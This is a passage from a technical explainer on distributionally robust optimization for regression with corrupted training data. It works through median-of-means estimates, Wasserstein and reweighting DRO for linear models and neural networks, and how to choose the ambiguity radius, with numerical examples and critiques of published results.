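For contaminated data, the estimate is a median of means. The method randomly splits the training points into blocks, averages the loss within each block and takes the median of the block averages. Suppose we split the ten targets into five blocks of two and use the absolute loss. For a prediction of 2, the block with the wrong target has an average loss of 49 and the other four have zero. The median is zero, whereas the ordinary average over all ten targets is 9.8.

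The blocks must be small enough that most of them contain no corrupted points. At η = 0.2, a random block of three points has about a 51% chance of being clean, and a block of four has about a 41% chance.

Since each candidate model is one of its own tests, the adversary can raise its loss at most r above L̂. The resistance to outliers therefore comes from the median of means, while the DRO step helps with computation. A median of means is usually not convex in the coefficients, so minimising it directly can be hard, but the worst-case loss over the set is convex for a linear model with the absolute loss. Fang and colleagues draw several hundred random test models, enforce the condition only for those, and solve the resulting convex problem. Using fewer tests enlarges the set of distributions available to the adversary, so the approximation is cautious.

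For a single model, the estimate falls short of the true loss by at most

4√e · σ · Γ(η) · √((1 + log(1/γ))/n), where Γ(η) = √(2(1 + 2η)) / (1 − 2η)^(3/2)

with probability at least 1 − γ. Here σ² is an upper limit on the variance of the loss on clean data. The factor Γ(η) is 1.4 without contamination, 3.6 at 20% and 21 at 40%.

The conditions of Fang and colleagues' result do not support their claim that the estimator keeps a 1/√n rate of convergence with a constant fraction of outliers. The result requires γ to be at most exp(−(1 − 2η)²·n/8), so log(1/γ) grows in proportion to n and cancels the n in the bound's denominator. At η = 0.2, the bound never drops below about 5σ, however large the sample. A guarantee that holds for all models at once requires a still larger radius, which grows roughly with the square root of the number of coefficients.

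### A comparison with 20% corrupted points

In July 2026, Fang and colleagues tested their method on linear regression with the absolute loss, comparing it with ordinary Wasserstein DRO and with Nietert and colleagues' outlier-robust version. They ran the outlier-robust version with assumed outlier fractions of η and 2η.

Each trial used newly drawn true coefficients β of length 1, normally distributed inputs x, and clean targets exactly equal to β·x. Then 20% of the training points (x, y) were replaced with (Cx, −C²y + 0.1). With C = 10, the corrupted inputs are ten times too large, and the corrupted targets are a hundred times too large and have the wrong sign. The corrupted points almost perfectly fit a model with coefficients −10β.

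The first experiment kept C at 10 and varied the sample size from 10 to 100 and the number of inputs from 1 to 50. Each combination had 50 trials, with 1,000 clean test points per trial. For every method, a fifth of the training data was held out for tuning, and the score on that fifth excluded the largest 20% of the residuals.

Ordinary Wasserstein DRO barely improved with more data. Fang and colleagues explain that its ball is centred on the contaminated sample, so extra data brings extra outliers for the model to fit. The corrupted points are a fifth of the sample, but each has ten times the weight of a clean point in the fit, so they outweigh the clean ones by 2 to 0.8. In a large sample, ERM with the absolute loss settles on −10β, and more data only estimates this wrong model more precisely. The penalty is too weak to correct it. With Euclidean distance, even the largest radius in the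 search, r = 1, would shrink the coefficients only to about −3.3β. That model has a mean error of about 3.4 on clean data, compared with 0.8 for always predicting zero.

The outlier-robust version did reasonably well with few inputs but lost its advantage as their number grew. With 50 inputs, the median-of-means method was clearly the best. Fang and colleagues attribute this to distances becoming less informative in high dimensions. With one input, the typical (root mean square) distance from the origin is about 1.4 for a clean point and 100 for a corrupted one, a ratio of 71. With 50 inputs, the distances are about 7.1 and 122, and the ratio falls to 17. A limit on spread loose enough for the clean points then leaves more room for the corrupted ones.

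The second experiment used 50 training points and 10 inputs, and varied C from 5 to 20. The loss of the outlier-robust version was highest at moderate values of C and began to fall only when C was very large. Fang and colleagues explain that moderate outliers are already harmful but not yet far enough away for the method to discard them reliably. The constant-prediction example showed the same pattern, and its error was largest at a wrong target of 17. The loss of the median-of-means method stayed nearly flat.

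Part of that stability may come from a limit that Fang and colleagues placed on the length of their method's coefficient vector. The limit is the square root of the number of inputs, which is 3.2 for 10 inputs and 7.1 for 50. The planted model −10β has a length of 10, so their method could not have returned it in any of the tests. They describe no such limit for the other methods. In the second experiment the limit also rules out −Cβ for every C, and the fit can go no further in that direction than −3.2β, whether C is 5 or 20.

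The comparison also leaves out some simpler methods. Fang and colleagues computed plain LAD regression in every trial but did not report its results, and they included neither trimming nor direct minimisation of the median of means. Because the clean targets had no noise, any method that picked out enough clean points would have recovered β exactly. The results are good evidence that a robust estimate of the loss works better than a Wasserstein ball against this particular attack, but they don't show how much of the gain is due to DRO.

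## How is the method applied to neural networks?

For networks with one hidden layer, Wasserstein DRO has an exact form that standard software can solve, although its ambiguity set is not a ball around the original data. For deeper networks, researchers approximate the worst case. They designed most of these approximations to protect a trained network from altered inputs, not to protect training from wrong data. Reweighting DRO needs no such approximation, but it has no errors left to reweight once a network fits every training point.

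### What changes when the model is a network

A linear prediction has the same slope everywhere, and the penalty formula for linear regression depends on this. Most regression networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each hidden neuron is therefore on in one region and off in the rest, and the slope of the prediction changes at the boundary.

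A network with one input and two hidden neurons shows the problem:

ŷ = 3·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1)

The prediction is 0 for negative x, rises with a slope of 3 until x = 1, and then stays at 3. Suppose every training point has x = 2 and y = 3, and the adversary can move only inputs. The absolute loss is not convex in the input. It is 0 at x = 2 and 3 at x = −2, so convexity would require it to be at most 1.5 at the midpoint, x = 0, but it is 3 there.

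Kuhn and colleagues' proof that the penalty equals the worst case requires a convex loss, and here the two differ. The growth rate of the loss is 3, so at r = 0.1 an order-1 ball gives a penalty of 0.3. But the adversary has to move a point across the flat stretch from 2 to 1 before the loss starts to rise. In the worst case, it moves 5% of the points from 2 to 0, which raises the average loss by only 0.15.

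A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. A neuron with input weight w and output weight v predicts v·ReLU(w·x). At x = 1, the weight pairs (1, 1) and (2, ½) both predict 1, while the pair halfway between them, (1.5, 0.75), predicts 1.125. If the target is 1, the loss is zero for the first two pairs and positive for the third. Training could therefore stop at a poor solution even with an exact formula for the worst case.

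### An exact form for one hidden layer

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Shallow Convex Neural Networks* (Pallage and Lesage-Landry, 2024) avoids both difficulties for networks with one hidden layer. Its main application is forecasting the energy use of buildings, where faulty sensors and meter outages put errors into the training data.

The method first fixes the on-off patterns of the neurons. A neuron's weights determine which training points switch it on, and a finite training set allows only finitely many patterns. With the pattern fixed, the neuron's output is linear in its weights. Pilanci and Ergen showed in 2020 that listing every pattern makes training such a network a convex problem. The full list is usually far too long, since 1,000 points with ten inputs can have about 5 × 10²¹ patterns. Pallage and Lesage-Landry therefore draw P random vectors s₁, …, s_P before training,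 and count pattern i as on for an input x when sᵢ·x ≥ 0.

The next step makes one copy of x for each pattern and replaces the copy with zeros if the pattern is off. For example, x could be (2, 1), where 2 is the actual input and 1 is a constant that gives each neuron an intercept.

| Sampled vector | sᵢ·x | Pattern | Copy of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 1 | on | (2, 1) |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | off | (0, 0) |
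| (1, 1) | 3 | on | (2, 1) |

The three copies together are (2, 1, 0, 0, 2, 1). The method includes this list twice, because some neurons must raise the prediction and others must lower it. This turns the two original entries into 12 features, written x̂ below.

Each pattern i has a weight vector νᵢ for a neuron that raises the prediction and ωᵢ for one that lowers it. If β lists all the νᵢ followed by all the −ωᵢ, the prediction is β·x̂, a linear model in the expanded features. Training constrains νᵢ·x and ωᵢ·x to be at least 0 at every training point where pattern i is on, and at most 0 where it is off. ReLU neurons with these weights then follow the chosen patterns on the training data.

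Since the model is now linear, the earlier formula for the absolute loss applies, and the objective is

(1/n) · [|y₁ − β·x̂₁| + … + |yₙ − β·x̂ₙ|] + r · ‖(−β, 1)‖∗

If distance is the sum of the changes in all coordinates, the optimisation problem is a linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints. If distance is Euclidean, it is a second-order cone program, which also allows limits on the length of a vector. Standard solvers find the global minimum in both cases. The user needs to choose only the maximum number of neurons and the radius. The user can also add convex constraints on the predictions, such as requiring that predicted energy use at the training points is not negative.

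The penalty depends on the choice of distance. In the linear program, the penalty is r times the largest entry of (−β, 1) in absolute value, so it doesn't affect the fit until some coefficient exceeds 1 in absolute value. The size of the coefficients depends on the units of the inputs and the target.

The absolute loss protects a network less than a straight line. In the example with nine correct targets of 2 and one of 100, the model could not fit the wrong target without missing the other nine. If the ten points have different inputs, a network with enough patterns can fit the wrong target and leave its other predictions almost unchanged. Protection against a label outlier then has to come from the penalty or a limit on the number of neurons.

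### What the radius measures in the expanded space

The Wasserstein ball surrounds the expanded sample rather than the original one. Pallage and Lesage-Landry describe the two spaces as closely related, but distances in one are not proportional to distances in the other. With the three vectors in the table, moving the input from 2 to 2.1 changes four copies by 0.1 each, a Euclidean distance of 0.2. Moving it from 0.999 to 1.001 switches one pattern on and another off, a distance of about 2.8. The second change is 50 times smaller than the first in the original data but about 14 times as large in the expanded data.

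The adversary can also create points that match no possible input. In a genuine expanded point, all the active copies are identical, but the adversary may change just one of them. The radius r therefore does not measure distance between original data points. Someone who knows that a temperature sensor is wrong by half a degree on average cannot convert that into a value of r and has to tune r instead.

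Pallage and Lesage-Landry state that under certain conditions the convex form and the corresponding ReLU network also agree on new inputs. This agreement can fail because the constraints cover only the training points. Suppose the training inputs are −1 and 2, the sampled vector is (1, −1), and training gives ν = (1, 0) and ω = (0, 0), which satisfy the constraints. At a new input of 0.5 the pattern is off, so the convex form predicts 0, while a ReLU neuron with the same weights predicts 0.5. The convex form also jumps from 0 to 1 when the input reaches 1.

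Such jumps may partly explain the instability that Pallage and Lesage-Landry found in their tests. They wrote a mixed-integer program that finds the largest change in the convex form's prediction when an original input changes slightly. On a public energy-efficiency data set, this change reached the millions when regularisation was weak, partly because the predictions had been scaled back to their original units. Stronger regularisation generally reduced it. A ball in the expanded space can therefore make the model more stable in the original space, although r does not give the amount of added stability.

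The error bound has the same form as Chen and Paschalidis's bound for linear regression. Let R be a limit on the size of the original data points, R̂ a limit on the size of the expanded ones, and B a limit on the dual norm of (−β, 1). With probability at least 1 − γ, the expected absolute error on new data exceeds the average training loss by at most

2ψ/√n + B·R̂·√(8·log(2/γ)/n)

where ψ is 2P·B·R if distance is the sum of the changes and √(2P)·B·R if it is Euclidean. Quadrupling the number of patterns P quadruples the first term in one case and doubles it in the other. R̂ can grow at the same rates.

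The bound is large even in a favourable case. With 100 patterns, 3,000 training points, R = 1 and B = 1 (its smallest possible value), the Euclidean bound at 95% confidence can be about 1.9, whereas a model that always predicts zero has an error of at most 1 on such data. As in linear regression, the bound applies to new data from the contaminated distribution, not to clean data.

The method handles only one output and does not yet run on graphics processors, the hardware used for most modern network training. Solving time rises with the number of neurons, training points and inputs. Pallage and Lesage-Landry call the method fairly fast for the sizes they needed, below 300 neurons and 3,000 training points.

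### Limiting the slope of a deep network

For deeper networks, one option is to replace the worst case with an upper bound equal to the average training loss plus r times the loss's fastest growth rate (its Lipschitz constant). *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which this bound is exact for an order-1 ball. One is that, from some starting point, the loss keeps rising at its fastest rate however far the point moves. A network that predicts 3·ReLU(x) meets this condition, but the two-neuron network does not, because it is flat far from zero.

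The growth rate of a deep network is hard to compute, so Liu and colleagues bound it by multiplying one number per layer. For each neuron, they add up the absolute values of its incoming weights, including the intercept in hidden layers, and they take the largest sum in the layer. If a hidden layer's largest sum is below 1, they use 1 instead. In the two-neuron network, the hidden layer gives 2 and the output layer gives 6, so the bound is 12, four times the true growth rate of 3. The bound is loose because they calculate it as if the largest effects in all layers could occur together.

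They cap the product at K, which limits the networks that training may choose from. A higher cap lets the network fit a more complicated function, but raises the possible worst-case loss by an amount proportional to r·K. For m inputs and a true function with smoothness α, the best balance between these two effects gives an error bound that shrinks like n^(−α/(2m + 3α)), apart from logarithmic factors. With ten inputs and α = 1 (roughly, a function with bounded slope), halving the bound takes about eight million times as much data. The radius r must also shrink as n grows.

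Liu and colleagues give contaminated training data as one reason for using the method. In their example, every recorded target is y + g(x), so least squares learns the true function plus g. The error g(x) has an average size of at most r, so the clean distribution lies in a ball of radius r around the contaminated one. For the absolute loss, they prove that a network's excess loss on clean data is at most its excess worst-case loss plus 4r.

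This is useful when all the errors are small. In the ten-target example, however, the contaminated distribution is 9.8 from the clean one, so the extra term alone is about 39, while the plain mean of those targets, 11.8, is wrong by only 9.8. The worst-case objective may also contribute little to the guarantee, because moving the data by r on average changes the absolute loss of any network under the cap by at most r·(K + 1). Ordinary training with the same cap therefore has a bound of the same order.

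However, a limit on slope can stop a network from fitting an isolated label outlier. Suppose all the clean targets are 2, and a wrong target of 100 lies at a distance Δ from the nearest clean input. The network needs a slope of at least h/Δ to raise its prediction by h at that point. With the absolute loss, this lowers the average training loss by h/n but raises the penalty by at least r·h/Δ. Fitting the wrong target therefore increases the training objective if r is larger than Δ/n, however large the target is. With 1,000 training points and Δ = 0.1, any r above 0.0001 is enough.

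Here the absolute loss alone is not enough to make the network ignore such a point, so the penalty is also needed, whereas in the earlier linear example the penalty contributed nothing. The protection weakens when k wrong targets are close together, because the threshold rises to k·Δ/n. It also weakens if the clean function is steep somewhere, because the penalty depends on the steepest slope anywhere, and the network can then be equally steep near the outlier without increasing the penalty.

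### Penalising the slope at the training points

Instead of bounding the slope everywhere, a method can measure it where the data are. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, note that the exact worst case is out of reach for expressive networks and approximate it for small r:

worst-case loss ≈ average training loss + r · Υ

For an order-2 ball, this is Kuhn and colleagues' approximation for smooth losses, and Υ is the root mean square size of the loss's gradient with respect to the inputs. Bai and colleagues propose two ways to train with this approximation. One adds r·Υ to the training loss. The other shifts each input in the direction that raises its loss fastest, by a distance proportional to the size of the loss's gradient at that input, and trains on the shifted inputs. Because Υ depends on the whole training set and networks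 train on small batches, both methods reuse gradient information from the previous pass through the data. The 2023 paper tested neither method.

The two-neuron network's slope is zero at x = 2, so its gradient penalty is zero even though the steep part is only 1 unit away. The table compares the approximations with the true rise in the worst-case loss at r = 0.1.

| Increase in the absolute loss | Order-1 ball | Order-2 ball |
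|---|---|---|
| True worst case | 0.15 | 0.0075 |
| r times the true growth rate | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| r times the product over layers | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| r times the gradient at the training points | not applicable | 0 |

The true increase at order 2 is 0.75·r², which a first-order approximation omits. Liu and colleagues prove that the approximation's error at order 2 is at most r² times the fastest rate at which the gradient changes. In a ReLU network the gradient jumps at each boundary, so that rate is infinite and the bound does not apply. In practice, Bai and colleagues found that their estimated lower bound on accuracy was higher than the measured accuracy for some networks when attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range.

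The gradient penalty is a weak defence against label outliers. With the squared loss, the gradient at a training point is twice the residual times the slope of the network. A point that the network fits exactly adds nothing to the penalty, however steep the network is there, so the network can reduce the penalty by fitting a wrong target. With the absolute loss, the gradient doesn't depend on the residual's size, but the network can still fit a wrong target with a narrow, smooth bump that is flat at its peak.

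The follow-up, *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025), tested training on shifted inputs. It started with image classifiers that already resisted attacks on individual images, and trained them for up to 20 more passes through CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. To reduce computation, it estimated Υ from a random tenth of the training set and gave more of the attack budget to batches with larger gradients. The extra training made the classifiers more accurate under attacks that spread a shared budget unevenly over the images, without losing their resistance to ordinary attacks. The gains were smaller for classifiers first trained on 20 to 100 million synthetic images.

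### Charging the adversary a fixed price

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, keep the search for harmful points but drop the fixed budget. Instead of looking for the best price λ in the duality formula, their method chooses one and keeps it:

min over θ of the average over i of max over z of [ℓ(θ, z) − λ·‖z − zᵢ‖²]

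Each training step takes a data point, moves it by gradient ascent until the expression in brackets is close to its maximum, and then updates the network's weights using the loss at the new position. If the loss is smooth and λ is large enough, the expression is concave in z, so gradient ascent quickly finds its single peak. With ReLUs, finding the maximum is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every case efficiently), so Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth alternatives such as the exponential linear unit. Training took five to ten times as long as ERM. The problem is still not convex in the weights, so their convergence theorem guarantees only a point where the gradient is close to zero.

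The radius r depends on how far the points end up moving, so the user does not choose it. Bai and colleagues (2025) point out that a given λ may suit some radius but not be close to the best choice for the radius the user wants.

Contaminated data can make this mismatch worse. In a linear model with slope β, squared loss and fixed targets, the adversary moves a point with residual a by a·β/(λ − β²) when λ is above β². With β = 2 and λ = 8, the move is half the residual. If the residuals are 2, 1, 1, 2 and 20, and the last comes from a typing error, the root mean square move is 4.5 with that point and 0.8 without it. The error therefore makes the implied radius almost six times as large. The erroneous point also keeps its 98% share of the total loss, because the penalised loss is 2a² for every point.

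Sinha and colleagues, and Bai and colleagues in both of their papers, study test-time attacks, in which someone slightly alters an input to a finished model. Bai and colleagues hold the labels fixed, which Sinha and colleagues describe as the usual case in supervised learning. In a footnote to their 2023 paper, Bai and colleagues say that their results could extend to regression with a different distance. Liu and colleagues consider both contaminated training data and later changes in the population. Of these methods, only the shallow network of Pallage and Lesage-Landry is designed mainly for corrupted training sets.

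A method that moves inputs but keeps targets fixed treats a wrong target as correct throughout a neighbourhood, so the network is trained to predict the wrong value at nearby inputs too. If the loss is absolute, enough clean points in the same neighbourhood can outweigh the outlier. In a sparse region, the method may spread the error to nearby predictions.

### When the training loss reaches zero

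Reweighting DRO is easier to apply to a deep network, since each training step only computes the losses, chooses the weights and follows the gradient of the weighted loss. However, a network that fits every training point exactly has zero loss on each one, so its weighted average loss is zero whatever the weights. Such a network is optimal for both ERM and reweighting DRO.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, demonstrated this in classification. They divided the training data into known groups and minimised the average loss of the worst group. In Waterbirds, for example, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the smallest group, waterbirds against a land background, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images. CelebA is again the hair-colour task, and MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences that may agree or contradict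 each other. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

| Training | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ERM | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Standard | DRO | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on the weights | ERM | 21.3% | 37.8% | not listed |
| Strong penalty on the weights | DRO | 84.6% | 86.7% | not listed |
| Stopped early | ERM | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
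| Stopped early | DRO | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

Under standard training, both methods classified at least 99% of the worst group's training examples correctly. DRO had almost no advantage on two of the three data sets but was 17 points better on the third, Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues nevertheless describe the methods as performing similarly. Many different networks fit the training data almost perfectly, and the two methods may have found different ones.

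They then made the penalty on the network's weights at least a thousand times stronger than usual, or stopped training after a few passes. With either change, neither ERM nor DRO could fit all the training data. ERM lost accuracy on the rare groups, but DRO did not. With early stopping, DRO's average test accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 points lower than ERM's. On MultiNLI, early stopping helped but the stronger penalty did not.

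These experiments had no planted outliers, but the same reasoning applies to outliers. Suppose the ten targets, nine of 2 and one of 100, belong to ten different inputs. A flexible network can pass through all ten points, and its CVaR is then zero for any worst share. Reweighting does no harm in this case, but it doesn't protect the model either, because the network has fitted the wrong target exactly and will predict values near 100 for new inputs close to the outlier's input. If strong regularisation forces the network towards a constant, the losses are no longer zero, and CVaR with a worst share of one fifth pulls the prediction towards 51 for every input.

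Sagawa and colleagues' remedy therefore restores the conditions in which reweighting DRO amplifies outliers. Early stopping may be especially risky because a wrong target that conflicts with its neighbours is often slow to fit, so it is likely to have one of the highest losses when training stops. Reweighting whole groups reduces this risk but does not remove it. If all the weight goes to the 56 waterbirds on land, each of those images, including any with a wrong label, counts about 86 times as much as in ERM.

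Wasserstein DRO can still affect training when the training loss is zero, because moving a point can still raise its loss. Some of its approximations lose this advantage. With the squared loss, the gradient penalty is zero for any network that fits every point exactly. The objective with a fixed penalty weight λ on moving points is also zero for such a network if its slope never exceeds √λ, because no move can then raise the loss by more than the penalty. A network can therefore fit every wrong target and still minimise either objective.

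## Why is a worst-case model cautious, and what does the caution cost?

Training against the worst case raises the loss on the sample to lower it on the least favourable distributions nearby. For a small radius r the increase is tiny, but it grows faster than r. In large, clean samples, worst-case training does not improve average accuracy, so it can only be worthwhile when the data are scarce, wrong or about to change. Researchers have long disputed whether DRO is "too conservative", partly because "conservative" has several meanings.

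### Three meanings of conservatism

Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, observe that the field has no accepted definition of conservatism. Some researchers judge it by the size of the ambiguity set and others by the worst-case loss the method calculates. In regression, the word can refer to a loss estimate higher than the actual loss, to predictions that shrink towards a constant, or to accuracy lost when the distribution the model was trained to withstand never occurs. The last matters most to someone who needs good predictions, and it is what "conservatism" means here unless a source uses the word differently.

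Suppose that y = 2x + noise, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the inputs have a mean square of 1, and that the sample is clean and very large. The model is ŷ = βx, trained with squared loss, fixed targets and an order-2 Wasserstein ball of radius r, so training minimises √(1 + (2 − β)²) + r·|β|. The slope that minimises this is below 2 by r/√(1 − r²), a gap that grows with r until the slope reaches zero at r ≈ 0.89.

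| r | Fitted slope | Actual mean squared error | Worst-case error of the fitted slope | Worst-case error of the ERM slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.90 | 1.01 | 1.43 | 1.44 |
| 0.2 | 1.80 | 1.04 | 1.90 | 1.96 |
| 0.4 | 1.56 | 1.19 | 2.95 | 3.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 2.78 | 4.84 | 6.76 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

When r doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the overestimate of the loss roughly doubles, from 0.42 to 0.86, while the lost accuracy roughly quadruples, from 0.010 to 0.042. At small radii, therefore, the method overestimates its loss by much more than it reduces accuracy. At r = 1 the model predicts a constant, which the adversary cannot make worse by moving inputs, so the loss estimate is exactly right, but the error is five times that of ERM.

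The change can be abrupt. With the absolute loss, the slope of the earlier model fitted to ten clean points stayed correct until r reached 1, then dropped to zero. Not every kind of DRO shrinks predictions. In the example with nine targets of 2 and one of 100, CVaR reduced accuracy by moving the prediction away from the clean value, without shrinking it.

The last column of the table shows the benefit of caution. At r = 0.4, the robust slope raises the actual error by 0.19 and lowers the worst-case error by 0.29. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, argue that critics and defenders of DRO usually look only at the change in actual error. They propose measuring the benefit by worst-case sensitivity, the rate at which the expected loss rises as the ambiguity set grows from zero size. For small r, DRO approximately minimises the average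 loss plus a multiple of this sensitivity, so each value of r gives a nearly optimal compromise between average loss and sensitivity.

The definition of sensitivity depends on the ambiguity set. Gotoh and colleagues show that sensitivity is the standard deviation of the losses for smooth f-divergences, and the gap between the largest and smallest possible loss for total variation. A single outlier can dominate either quantity. Reducing sensitivity on a contaminated sample may therefore reduce sensitivity to the errors in the data by making the model fit them more closely.

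### Choosing r to cover the true distribution

The oldest rule makes the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) restates the formula for an order-1 ball, which Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn introduced:

r = [ log(c₁/γ) / (c₂·n) ]^(1/max(m, 2))

Here n is the sample size, m is the number of dimensions of a data point, and γ is the accepted probability that the ball does not contain the true distribution. The formula applies once n is large enough that r is at most 1. It also requires the data to have light tails, meaning that the average of exp(‖z‖ᵃ) is finite for some a above 1. Normally distributed data satisfy this condition, but data with exponential tails do not. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on m and on the tails, which users rarely know.

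At m = 10 this radius shrinks like n^(−1/10), so halving it takes 1,024 times as much data, compared with four times at a rate of n^(−1/2). With 1,000 points, the two rates give radii of 0.5 and 0.03 if we ignore the constants. By the formulas in the slope example, which also hold for several uncorrelated inputs when the true coefficient vector has length 2, these radii would raise the error by 33% and 0.1%. Much of Wasserstein DRO's reputation for excessive caution may come from the slower rate.

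*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) points out that covering the true distribution is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary. The worst-case loss only has to exceed the true loss for the models under consideration. In ten dimensions, a sample lies far from its distribution mainly because the points are sparse, and most of that distance is in directions that barely affect any one linear model.

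The faster rate comes with conditions, which differ between results:

- Blanchet, Kang and Murthy derived a radius of order 1/√n. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) credits this line of work with the first rule that escapes the problem of dimension, but the result describes the limit of large samples with a fixed number of dimensions.
- For order-1 balls, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives a radius of order √(log m / n). The data must have a probability density, and the losses must vary smoothly with the model's parameters.
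- According to *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026), a radius of order 1/√n also gives finite-sample guarantees for structured settings such as linear models. Gao later obtained finite-sample guarantees that do not depend on dimension, using a measure of how flexible the models are near the best one. *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (2024) notes that bounds of this type need a smooth loss, and the absolute loss has a corner at zero.

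All these rules assume that the sample comes from the distribution of interest. If the sample is contaminated, a shrinking ball eventually excludes the clean distribution, as happens under Chen and Paschalidis's rule for r.

Gotoh and colleagues have a more basic objection to coverage rules. A user who asks for 95% confidence has chosen that number without looking at the loss function or the data, so there is no reason to expect good predictions from it. They recommend plotting average loss against sensitivity for a range of radii and stopping where reducing sensitivity further would raise average loss sharply. In the slope example, cutting the slope from 2 to 1.80 raises average loss by 0.04, while cutting it from 1.56 to 0.67 adds 1.59.

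### When the validation data are bad too

Most practitioners choose r by cross-validation. If the held-back data come from the same contaminated source, it can favour a model that has learned the errors.

The ten-point slope example shows the problem: with a leverage outlier at (20, −20), small radii gave a slope of −1 and larger radii a slope of 0, while the correct slope was 2. Suppose the validation set also has nine points at (1, 2) and one at (20, −20). The table gives each slope's validation score under three rules, where trimming drops the largest error. It also includes scores for a validation set with two outliers in ten points.

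| Validation score | One outlier: slope −1 | One outlier: slope 0 | Two outliers: slope −1 | Two outliers: slope 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 2.7 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| Mean after trimming one point | 2.67 | 2 | 2.33 | 4 |
| Median absolute error | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Selecting by the mean gives the slope of −1, which is the worse of the two on clean data, and would lead the user to choose too small a radius. Selecting by the median or the trimmed mean gives the slope of 0. With two outliers, trimming one point is no longer enough, and the trimmed mean also gives the slope of −1.

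A label outlier alone can reverse the ranking of two models scored by squared error, as in the typing-error example. Chen and Paschalidis scored their penalties by median absolute error for this kind of reason, and Fang and colleagues dropped the largest fifth of the validation residuals.

These scores also have drawbacks. A median ignores the size of every error above it, so a model that predicts 60% of the points well and fails badly on the rest can get the best score. If the rest are genuine cases, the user never finds out that the model fails on them. Trimming has the same weakness on a smaller scale, and needs an estimate of η. Neither score can improve the fitted models, and in the example the best one available still had a slope of 0. A small, hand-checked validation set would avoid most of these difficulties.

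Cross-validation can also be unstable without any gross outliers. In *Robust Regression over Averaged Uncertainty*, Bertsimas and Ma (2024) added ten draws of random noise to the same data set and chose a penalty by cross-validation each time. When the noise could change every entry independently up to a fixed limit, all ten draws led to the same penalty in only 23% of cases, and to as many as six different penalties in 5%. Under two of the other three noise models, the ten draws always led to the same penalty.

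### The least cautious estimate and the most accurate model

Two of the strongest theoretical results about DRO are that its loss estimates are optimal and that it cannot fit a more accurate model than ordinary training does. These results are compatible because estimating a model's loss is a different task from making the model accurate.

Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, consider methods that estimate the expected loss from a sample of size n. A method disappoints when its estimate is lower than the true expected loss. They require the probability of disappointment to fall at least as fast as e^(−rn), whatever the true distribution is, and seek the method with the lowest estimates that meets this requirement. The unique solution is to use the worst-case expected loss over a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius r. This is an argument for DRO because they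 did not assume a worst-case approach at the start.

Their ball measures the divergence in the opposite direction from most reweighting DRO, so it includes distributions that give weight to outcomes missing from the sample. Its radius sets how quickly the risk of disappointment must fall, and the ball need not contain the true distribution with any particular probability.

If the n observations are independent and have a finite number d of possible outcomes, the chance of disappointment is at most (n + 1)ᵈ · e^(−rn). With ten outcomes and r = 0.05, this bound falls below 5% only at about 1,530 observations, so the guarantee is mainly useful for large samples or few outcomes.

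By conservatism, Van Parys and colleagues mean the amount by which the estimate exceeds the average loss on the sample. For small r it is approximately

√(2r) · (standard deviation of the losses)

Quadrupling r therefore doubles the margin. Outliers also increase the margin. In the ten-target example, a prediction of 2 gives nine losses of 0 and one of 98, so the standard deviation is 29.4. At r = 0.02 the formula adds 5.9 to an average loss of 9.8, although the true loss on clean data is zero. The method is the least conservative one for data drawn from the true distribution, but that result does not cover samples that contain errors.

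Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, studies the excess loss, meaning the fitted model's true loss minus that of the best model. Near the best model, the excess loss grows with the square of the error in the parameters. In the slope example it is (β − 2)². ERM's slope misses 2 by a sampling error e, which averages zero and has a variance of 1/n. The robust slope misses by about e − r, so its excess loss is

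(e − r)² = e² − 2er + r²

The middle term averages zero, which leaves an average excess loss of 1/n + r². With 100 training points, ERM has an average excess loss of 0.01, and DRO with r = 0.1 has 0.02. The middle term also makes the excess loss more variable, so caution does not make the results more predictable here.

Lam proves that this pattern is general. For f-divergence DRO, Wasserstein DRO and ordinary penalties, no sequence of radii that shrinks to zero improves on ERM in large samples. This holds for the average excess loss and for any measure that penalises large excess losses more heavily than small ones. Lam assumes that the solution varies smoothly with the data and the radius, that the number of parameters is fixed, and that the data are drawn independently from the distribution on which the model will be judged.

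DRO may still improve on ERM where the theorem's conditions don't hold, as with a small sample or a neural network that has more parameters than training points. In the slope example with fixed inputs, the best possible shrinkage of ERM's slope would lower the average excess loss from 1/n to 1/(n + ¼), a gain of only 0.25% at n = 100. With noise ten times as large, the gain at the same sample size would be 20%. But finding the best shrinkage requires knowing the true slope, and Gotoh and colleagues conclude that an improvement over ERM is not guaranteed and is likely to be small.

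Contaminated data also break Lam's conditions, but that alone does not favour DRO. If r shrinks to zero as the sample grows, ERM and DRO both approach the best model for the contaminated distribution. The ball gives lasting protection only if r stays above zero, and then some loss of accuracy on clean data also remains.

### Is the caution a result of assuming too little?

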